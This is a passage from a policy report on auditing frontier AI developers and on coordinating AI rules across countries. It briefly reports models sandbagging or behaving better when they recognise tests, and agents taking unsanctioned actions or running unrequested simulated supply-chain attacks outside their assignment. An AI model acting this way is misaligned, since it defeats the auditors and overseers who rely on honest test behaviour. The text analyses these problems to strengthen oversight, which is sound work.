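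Internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they work for the company they are checking. Hiring outside specialists to work under an internal chief auditor reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit alone independent enough to reassure outsiders.

METR and AISI are separate from the companies whose models they evaluate, but a model evaluation usually reveals little about how the company behaves. A full third-party audit also covers the company's conduct, using confidential internal information.

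The developer can give the auditor a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. For a public chatbot, the main claim might be that the chatbot will not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, and offer test results as evidence. If the model has the knowledge, the developer would have to argue instead that classifiers block dangerous requests, that breaking the classifiers takes an expert many hours, that staff notice and ban such attackers before they succeed, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the classifiers.

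Every step in the argument from safeguards is necessary, so an auditor can look for the weakest one. If an expert needs seven hours to break the classifiers and staff take two days to notice, the argument fails even though the classifiers are good. The argument that the model lacks the knowledge is simpler, but it fails if the model deliberately underperformed in the tests.

### Four levels of assurance

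Audits differ in how long they take and how much the auditors trust the company, and people who read the conclusion need to know both. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are very rough, and when they gave dates for levels 2 to 4 in January 2026, they assumed that companies and governments would invest early.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
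|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
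| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might report only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. At level 2, the auditor can discover carelessness, such as a skipped test or a selectively reported result, but assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At level 3, the auditor can examine anything and should catch most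 deliberate concealment. Level 4 is for situations, such as an agreement between rival states, in which even a determined and well-funded cheat must not succeed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Illinois will require an audit once a company's annual revenue reaches $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its annual revenue, so the fee alone is a weak objection. Staff time, delays and the risk of leaks probably matter more to the company.

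### Scope and criteria

An audit begins with a contract that defines what the auditor will examine. If the scope is narrow, the conclusion can be accurate but misleading. The auditor might find the public chatbot well protected and never see a research version that employees use with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company might also change a filter after the audit, or protect its public service while leaving the stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

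They propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's frontier laws leave out the last of these. A narrower scope makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but a company could pass an audit under such a law and still have a product that harms vulnerable users.

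The auditor also needs criteria specific enough that a company could fail them. Almost any test would satisfy a rule that the company "tests for biological risk". A better rule would require the company to complete a named test on the final version of the model before any employee uses it, and a named executive to sign the result. Auditors can take criteria from laws, industry standards and the company's own promises, but Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted set that is detailed enough for frontier AI. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

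### Choosing and paying the auditor

An Illinois law, the General Assembly's *SB0315*, will let a developer choose and pay its own auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

Brundage and colleagues would add public registers of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. This threshold would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm with five equal clients and no other business would earn 20% of its income from each. It could stay under the threshold by also working for smaller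 AI companies, but consulting for the developers it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

Few firms employ experts in biological weapons, computer security, machine learning and corporate governance, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the results, and Brundage and colleagues note that a similar rule has improved financial audits.

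### Access to models, records and staff

An auditor with a customer's access can only send requests to a model and read the replies. Deeper access includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and, at the highest levels, its weights. The auditor should also test a version without safeguards, because this shows what an attacker could do after breaking them.

Much of the evidence about the company's conduct is in its records. Incident reports, meeting notes and release decisions can show whether staff followed the rules, and interviews can show whether the written procedure resembles what they do. If computing records show that the company's chips performed far more calculations than its declared projects needed, the auditor should ask whether it has trained an undeclared model.

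Audits should also cover models that only employees use, since these can cause harm before release. Illinois will require large developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The auditor has to check compliance with the part of the law that contains this duty, so it could discover that a company had left an internal model out.

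The Illinois auditor will have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The audit provision does not specifically mention access to the models, so an auditor may have to argue that testing them is necessary. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking or copying. These precautions are reasonable for secrets that a rival or a foreign government would want, but they slow the audit and make its conclusions harder to check later.

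The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company cannot watch the tests and the auditor cannot take the model. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

### Testing and the number of runs

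Recent AISI tests show why an auditor should examine what an agent does as well as what it can do. In one study, AISI gave agents live internet access and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In a second study, run entirely in simulation, AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so the figure for Astra does not describe the public product.

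Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was four times as inclined to break the rules. The figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of those it starts. For an auditor, the lower figure is the more awkward one because a small test could easily miss it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

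(1 − p)^n

For Sol, the probability p of seeing the behaviour in a single run is 0.063. An auditor who did ten runs would have a 0.937^10, or about 52%, chance of missing it. The auditor would need 47 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| True rate | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 29.2% (Astra) | 3% | 9 |
| 8.2% (10 of 122 runs) | 43% | 36 |
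| 6.3% (Sol) | 52% | 47 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same formula shows how much an auditor can conclude from a clean result. After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30. A hundred clean runs rule out rates above about 3%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent would still fail about a thousand times if customers ran it a million times.

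These calculations assume that the test runs resemble real use. Three thousand runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks, because a model may behave well every time on one task and badly every time on another. An auditor with a fixed budget would often learn more by running many different tasks a few times each.

Sampling also limits the review of documents. Suppose a company approved 200 internal uses of its models in a year and skipped the required test for ten of them. An auditor who picked 20 approvals at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. A level 2 audit relies on such samples, so its report should give the size of each one.

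### Findings, publication and follow-up

The company normally sees a draft of the audit report and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep a record of these exchanges, so that an oversight body can see whether the company talked the auditor out of an unwelcome finding. The final report should state the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and list anything the company refused to show the auditor.

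In Illinois, the report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the law doesn't give them access to anything the developer is permitted to redact, so they could have trouble judging whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

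If the auditor finds deviations, it must recommend improvements, but the audit provision does not require the developer to adopt them. The attorney general can still seek a penalty if the findings reveal a violation.

Audit conclusions can go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues report that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company keeping that pace would release about three models between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring software settings automatically. An audit certificate would lapse when the facts behind it changed. A company might then put off a useful security fix to avoid a new review, so the auditor would have to define in advance which changes are large enough to require one.

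### What laws and companies have promised

Few of the current rules on auditing actually oblige a developer to hire an outside auditor.

| Measure | What it provides | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Someone must check risk management and report to the board | Voluntary to sign; the underlying Act is binding | Published July 2025; Act enforceable from August 2026 |
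| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large developers | Binding | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State designates independent verification organisations | Binding on the state agency, voluntary for developers | In force 1 January 2027; agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | State registry of AI auditors, with standards for them | State law about auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 |
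| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Company promises | Announced September 2026 |

Commitment 8 of the EU code requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of systemic risk is adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company can choose insiders or outsiders to do this work. Europe thus relies more on the AI Office's own powers than on private auditors.

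Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. A company that crosses the law's thresholds after October 2027 has 90 days before the audit duty begins. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first audits there will examine a newly binding framework. California has required a similar framework since January 2026, which should give auditors an earlier record to consult.

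The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit. An unfavorable audit report could hurt a company more than the fine by alarming customers, investors and insurers, provided the redactions leave enough for them to understand it.

California chose to build a supply of auditors before requiring anyone to use them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that the state's Government Operations Agency must designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks and convene working groups to identify standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, and CIO Dive reports that its registry will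 have standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Britain has no audit duty, one of the gaps the Commons committee wants to fill.

In the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump described the accord as morally binding, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable. A company that appointed a friendly auditor and gave it little access could plausibly claim to have complied.

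Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having them. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Someone who is present all year can notice problems that an annual visitor would miss, such as a safety test that staff shorten to meet a deadline. But the company can end a voluntary arrangement, and evaluators who share an office with its staff may gradually adopt their assumptions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show that evaluators inside a company may be unable to publish their best evidence.

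OpenAI also supports a legal duty. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal law requiring annual independent audits, with common standards that would let different jurisdictions use the same audit. The US government's testing centre would certify outside assessors and evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, so a weak version could leave developers with lighter duties than those Illinois has already enacted.

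### Models that recognise tests

An audit can miss violations even when everyone at the company is honest, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If a model broke its rules in 6.3% of real runs but recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the auditor would see violations in only about 0.6% of test runs. The auditor would then need about 475 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a violation, compared with 47 if the model recognised none of the tests. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would see no violations, however many runs were done.

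Auditors can respond by making tests more like ordinary work, studying records of real use, and looking for signs in the model's reasoning or internal activity that it has detected the test. The level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues describe include a search for deliberate underperformance. These methods should help, but AISI found that models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that reading their reasoning may become less reliable.

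Other parts of an audit do not depend on the model's behaviour. An auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, who can copy the weights, and how long staff take to shut a model down. The answers are the same whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. As models get better at detecting tests, auditors should therefore give more weight to containment and security.

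### Access, payment and the supply of auditors

A company that decides what an auditor sees can mislead the auditor without lying. It might offer its best-protected product for testing, or classify awkward records as too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues would adopt a partial remedy from financial auditing, in which an auditor who is refused access without a good reason draws an unfavourable conclusion and reports it. This discourages secrecy, but somebody has to judge which reasons are good, and they propose independent mediation for such disputes. Without mediation, an auditor who wants the contract renewed may accept a poor excuse.

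Payment creates the same temptation. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients. AI evaluators can also depend on a developer for their tools. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI, the developer under investigation, therefore helped determine how much work METR could do. This does not show that METR's findings were wrong, and METR might not have been able to afford the work without the credits.

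The Illinois ban on payment by results prevents only the most obvious form of influence, since an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. A public body could instead collect fees from all large developers and assign the auditors itself. Illinois will already charge developers for the cost of administering its law, so it could extend the charge to audits. Government staff could also do the audits, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, which also avoids giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. The political pressure on the US testing centre somewhat supports this view.

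Either system needs qualified people, and Latham & Watkins expects a short-term shortage. Accountants may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or have ties to the companies. Illinois legislators raised this worry, and the bill's House sponsor answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The legislature still moved the start from 2027 to 2028. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, also concludes that California needs a stronger pool of evaluators and assessors.

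The shortage may be manageable at first because only a few companies are large enough to need an audit, and partnerships between accounting firms and specialist laboratories could probably cover them. If other governments introduce similar duties at about the same time, or if auditors move to level 3 and stay for years, the same small group of experts would have far more work. A rushed expansion could then produce auditors who check that documents exist but can't judge whether the tests they describe are any good.

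### Criteria that the developer wrote

Illinois requires the auditor to check compliance with the law's transparency and risk management duties, which include following a framework that the developer writes itself. A developer can therefore make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The audit does not have to cover the law's section on reporting critical safety incidents, so an auditor could approve a developer that had failed to report one.

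According to Latham & Watkins, every framework must cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations before deployment and the security of unreleased weights. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and criticise weak promises. Auditors can also start quickly by checking a company against its own rules while experts still disagree about what the rules should be.

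In the longer run, auditors need common minimum criteria that developers can help draft but cannot set alone. California's working groups could produce some of these. Public bodies should also publish the criteria they use. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to release the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models, which was still unpublished in September. When a model passes a review with secret criteria, the public cannot tell how demanding the review was.

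## Deciding what needs coordination across borders

An audit law works only on companies that have a reason to obey it. A developer with many customers in Illinois will probably open its records to an auditor there, but it could withdraw from a small country that asked for the same. Most governments have no frontier developer to inspect, so they depend on rules that other countries make. The case for making rules jointly is strong for a few tasks and weak for many others.

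### The limits of domestic rules

An attacker in one country can use a model on servers in another to hack a hospital in a third. The third country's government can try to prosecute the attacker, but it has no say over the model's safeguards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the global South as especially vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to withstand and limit the damage. The panel also found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a safeguard may work well in California but badly in Ethiopia.

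The panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, so the two countries accounted for 88% of the total. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China had 15%. Most other governments therefore share Britain's difficulty in inspecting how companies train their models. US government decisions can also affect them directly. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 temporarily cut off close allies in Europe as well, according to Business Standard.

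The same concentration makes an agreement to limit very large training runs simpler, because a deal between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of the known computing power in these clusters. But the two countries are rivals, so the small number of parties does not make an agreement likely.

National rules for closed models also lose much of their effect when an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, near the top of the four-to-seven-month range in AISI's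 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same error affected Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap it shows would really be nearly eight months. AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did much worse than the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A country that requires strong safeguards on closed models may therefore be protected for something like half a year, after which its protection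 depends partly on what developers elsewhere release.

Competition also discourages restraint. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible because a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. But it makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are, which no single company can control. Anthropic still delayed its next model in November, so competition has not ruled out restraint.

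Developers also have reason to want coordination, because several governments may ask them for much the same test. If ten governments each required a separate $1 million audit, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on audits, compared with 0.2% for a single audit. It would also have to show its secrets to ten teams. This is mostly a future problem because few laws yet require an outside audit, but the United Nations panel has already found contradictory rules and compliance costs in some countries' AI laws.

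### A game between two countries

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what kind of coordination a task needs. In this example, two countries each decide whether to make their developers adopt a costly mitigation. Each wants to avoid a disaster and stay ahead of the other. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better. The two right-hand columns differ only in how much a country gains by skipping the mitigation while the other adopts it.

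| Choices | Payoffs if skipping alone is worth 4 | Payoffs if skipping alone is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both mitigate | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one mitigates | 0 for the country that mitigates, 4 for the other | 0 for the country that mitigates, 2 for the other |
| Neither mitigates | 1 each | 1 each |

If the other country mitigates, a country gets a payoff of 3 by mitigating too and 4 by skipping mitigation. If the other country does not mitigate, a country gets 0 by mitigating and 1 by skipping. Skipping is better by 1 in both cases, so both countries skip and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because even a country that fully believes the other's promise gains by breaking its own.

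The countries need enforcement. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q and the violator then loses f, mitigation becomes the better choice once

q × f > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10.

Countries that face the same choice every year can also punish each other by ending their cooperation. Suppose each country values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, and both stop mitigating for good once one of them is found to have cheated. A cheat who escapes detection for k years gets 4 a year during that time and 1 a year afterwards, while an honest country gets 3 every year. Weighting the years by d, honesty is at least as good if

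3 ≥ 4(1 − d^k) + d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3

For cooperation to hold, d, the weight a government gives next year's payoffs relative to this year's, has to be at least 0.33 if detection takes one year and at least 0.69 if it takes three. Slow detection makes cooperation much harder, especially for a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years and cares little about what happens later.

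Now lower the payoff for skipping alone from 4 to 2. A country whose rival mitigates gets 3 by mitigating and only 2 by skipping, so it has no reason to cheat. But a country that mitigates alone still gets 0, when it could have had 1 by skipping. It is now stable for both countries to mitigate, and also for neither to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If a country believes that the other will mitigate with probability p, it expects 3p from mitigating and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from skipping. Mitigation is better when

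3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2

The problem is now trust rather than enforcement. Neither country needs to threaten the other, but each needs enough evidence that the other will probably keep its word. Inspections are still useful as reassurance. The countries can also reduce what a country loses by mitigating alone. If the payoff for mitigating alone rose from 0 to 0.5, for example, a country would only need to believe there was a one-in-three chance that the other would join in.

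The more realistic payoff depends on the danger. A country whose developer loses control of a model would probably suffer at least as much as its rivals, so the payoff for skipping precautions against that danger looks more like 2. A government may see a powerful hacking model with few restrictions as an advantage over other states, so the payoff in that case looks more like 4. Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so good evidence about loss of control could itself turn a problem of enforcement into one of trust. Closing large markets to untested models could have a similar effect, because skipping the tests would then be worth less.

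The game treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a company may profit from a risk that harms its own country. It also has only two players, so it leaves out the possibility that a third country could publish an open-weight model that undoes the efforts of both.

### The World Internet Conference study

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference, examined how well prepared countries are to deal with frontier AI and where they should coordinate. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study.

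The study is international but not fully independent. Its listed contributors include British, French and German experts as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the Chinese state news site People.cn, but none of the leading American developers. The writing group came from the conference and Chinese academic institutions. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech at the conference's summit in Wuzhen on 3 November, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, had praised China's approach to AI governance a few months earlier. The writers state that they do not speak for any institution or country, but they were assessing their own government along with 23 others.

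The researchers graded the 24 countries on 22 measures, using public records up to 31 August 2026. The top two of the five grades count as "relatively stable arrangements". The countries did best on setting standards and monitoring risks, where about two-thirds reached one of these two grades. On eight measures, fewer than 30% of the countries did.

| Measure | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
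|---|---|
| Mitigation, permissions and control over deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Governance of data, supply chains and open-source systems | 5 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registration of AI systems, activity audits and detection of anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Boundaries of responsibility among developers, providers and users | About a quarter |
| Resources and capacity for governing AI, including government's own use | 7 of 24 |
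| Cross-border alerts, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |

These figures are rough. Each country counts for about 4 percentage points, so one changed grade could lift a measure with seven countries above 30%. The researchers also recorded an arrangement as absent when they found no public evidence of it. On mitigation and deployment, a country could reach the top two grades only if its authorities had suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government with strong powers that it had not needed to use would therefore get a low grade.

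The general pattern is still believable. The Commons committee found independently that Britain, one of the 24 countries, has no general duty to report incidents. Governments plausibly find it easier to join international meetings, as more than half of the sample do, than to share alerts or practise for emergencies together.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose five areas of coordination:

- safety evaluations, starting with shared methods and joint tests, and perhaps leading to mutual recognition of results;
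- verification of safety commitments, through records, tests of how models behave, and technical checks of hardware;
- incident reporting, with common report forms, contact points in each country and joint exercises;
- agents and open-weight models, with records of what agents are permitted to do and staged releases for riskier models;
- help for countries with fewer resources, including cheap public tools, training and materials in local languages.

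Most of the list would help countries that want to cooperate but do not yet trust each other. Shared tests and records would make it easier for each government to believe that the others are keeping their promises. The proposals would do much less to deter a government that gains by cheating, because they contain no penalty for breaking a commitment. They also leave out military uses of AI, where the temptation to cheat is probably greatest.

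### The case against coordination

National competition is the most politically powerful objection. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told other governments in September that the United States wanted more growth and innovation around the world. Some American analysts also doubt that limits would keep China behind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that even successful controls on training compute may not prevent Chinese advantages, because open models need less compute to deploy and China can collect valuable data from using them in its factories. On this view, if the United States slowed down, it would lose its lead and gain little safety.

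This objection has some force because the lead is short. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third of the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models in general capability. If every leading American company paused for longer than the gap, open-weight models might catch up, although their progress might also slow if their developers had been learning from the leaders' outputs. The objection is a good argument against a long pause by one country alone, but a poor one against a pause that rivals share, and it hardly applies to mitigations such as protecting the weights, which help a country keep its lead.

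Washington and Beijing also object to giving up control. The US centre's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese state news outlet ECNS, argues that safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off from technology. According to Business Standard, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

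Smaller countries have a stronger sovereignty objection than either. ECNS cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. These countries could reasonably resent rules that others wrote for them. But a government without its own testers has little control over the foreign models its hospitals and banks use, and shared test results would give it more. Sharing results also leaves each government free to decide how to respond to them. The objection is much stronger against binding rules, which should therefore be few and open to input from the countries they affect.

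Companies and intelligence agencies worry about exposing secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's study. Test questions can also be dangerous, because a list of tasks that show whether a model can help with a weapon is partly a guide to making one. Governments can reduce the problem by exchanging conclusions instead of the underlying evidence, though the receiving country then has to trust the one that did the test. They can also begin with open-weight models. AISI and the US centre could test Kimi K3 from its published weights, without needing Moonshot AI's secrets.

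International rules may also suit the largest firms. The United Nations panel warned that having so few developers risks regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. Capture could produce heavy rules that keep out small rivals, as Brivael Le Pogam feared, but it can also produce weak ones. Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman all attended the G20 technology meeting in September and supported the American call for a hands-off approach. With a single international standard, lobbyists need to influence only one set of rules instead of many. Governments can limit the companies' influence by publishing who proposed each clause and by exempting small developers, but they probably cannot remove it, because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

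A common standard could also be too low. The United States, China and Russia supported the G20's Carolina Principles, but the principles are non-binding and call for a lighter touch. Suppose five countries would accept waits of 0, 14, 30, 60 and 90 days before a company uses a new model for AI research. If all five have to agree, the common wait is 0 days. If the four willing countries adopt 14 days as a minimum, three of them can still require longer waits at home. A minimum that allows stricter national rules is therefore safer than a uniform standard, though companies may move work to the country that requires the least.

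Huang and other critics would regulate only demonstrated harm, and at the G20 meeting he advised governments to leave product safety to companies. A detailed treaty in 2026 could lock in the wrong measures for years, so governments might prefer short agreements that expire unless renewed. Waiting is also risky. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments that had already drafted and tested some rules would be less likely to adopt bad ones in a panic.

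Finally, countries can learn from one another's rules if the rules differ. Illinois will require audits while California's verification scheme stays voluntary, and in a few years researchers may be able to tell which approach uncovers more problems. Countries may also need different rules because their conditions differ. The United Nations panel cited evidence that employment fell by about 15%, relative to other work, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. A common rule about jobs might suit neither country. Comparing rules, however, requires countries to record the same things in the same way, which takes some coordination. It is also a bad way to learn about disasters, because a failed experiment may harm people in a country that chose to be more careful.

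### Sorting the tasks

The objections are strongest against broad, binding rules, so governments should keep those rules for tasks where nothing weaker would work. Binding common rules make most sense when one country's failure would seriously harm others and a country that acted alone would put itself at a serious disadvantage.

| Task | Harm to others if one country fails | Disadvantage of acting alone | Suitable arrangement |
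|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or internal use of the most dangerous models | High | High | Common rules |
| Open-weight release of models above an agreed danger level | High | High | Common rules |
| Safeguards, weight security and containment | High | Usually modest | National rules, with shared information about attacks and failures |
| Incident and vulnerability reports | High | Low | Shared information |
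| Evaluations and audits | Moderate | Mainly duplicated work | National duties, with shared methods and results |
| Liability, whistleblower protection and penalties for misuse | Usually low | Low | National rules |
| AI in schools, workplaces and public services | Low | Low | National rules |

Few tasks clearly need common rules, and those few are the hardest to agree on. A government that stopped its companies from training a dangerous model would immediately fall behind any rival that continued, so it would want its rivals to promise to stop too, and a way to check that they had. Common rules on training would need the United States and China to sign, but not every country at first, because so few have the computing power.

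Information sharing is easier to arrange because a country often benefits from telling others what it knows. If Japan learns of a new jailbreak and warns Canada, both can press developers to fix it, and Japan loses nothing unless the warning leaks to attackers. The same is true of most containment failures. Developers already have good reasons to prevent a model from escaping or its weights from being stolen, so each government can require these protections at home and tell the others when they fail and why.

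Countries can handle other problems on their own, even when the technology comes from abroad. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, for example, a deepfake video on social media falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recount that the platform removed it after complaints. This did not require a treaty, and Ireland can decide for itself how strictly to treat such videos in future.

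The need for coordination across borders is hardest to judge for open-weight release. The harm can spread anywhere, but so can the benefits, particularly to countries that cannot afford to train their own models. The United Nations panel pointed out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot later cut off a country's access. After the American restrictions of June, that protection is valuable even to rich allies of the United States. A common rule should therefore apply only to models that exceed an agreed danger level in tests that several governments accept, and leave countries free to publish and use the rest.

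## Making one country's tests and audits usable in another

Several governments can rely on the same test only if they know how the testers ran it and would have got much the same result themselves. Two careful teams can report very different scores for the same model, so a government that receives a foreign result has to find out how the testers set up the test and whether they were competent and honest.

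### What has to match

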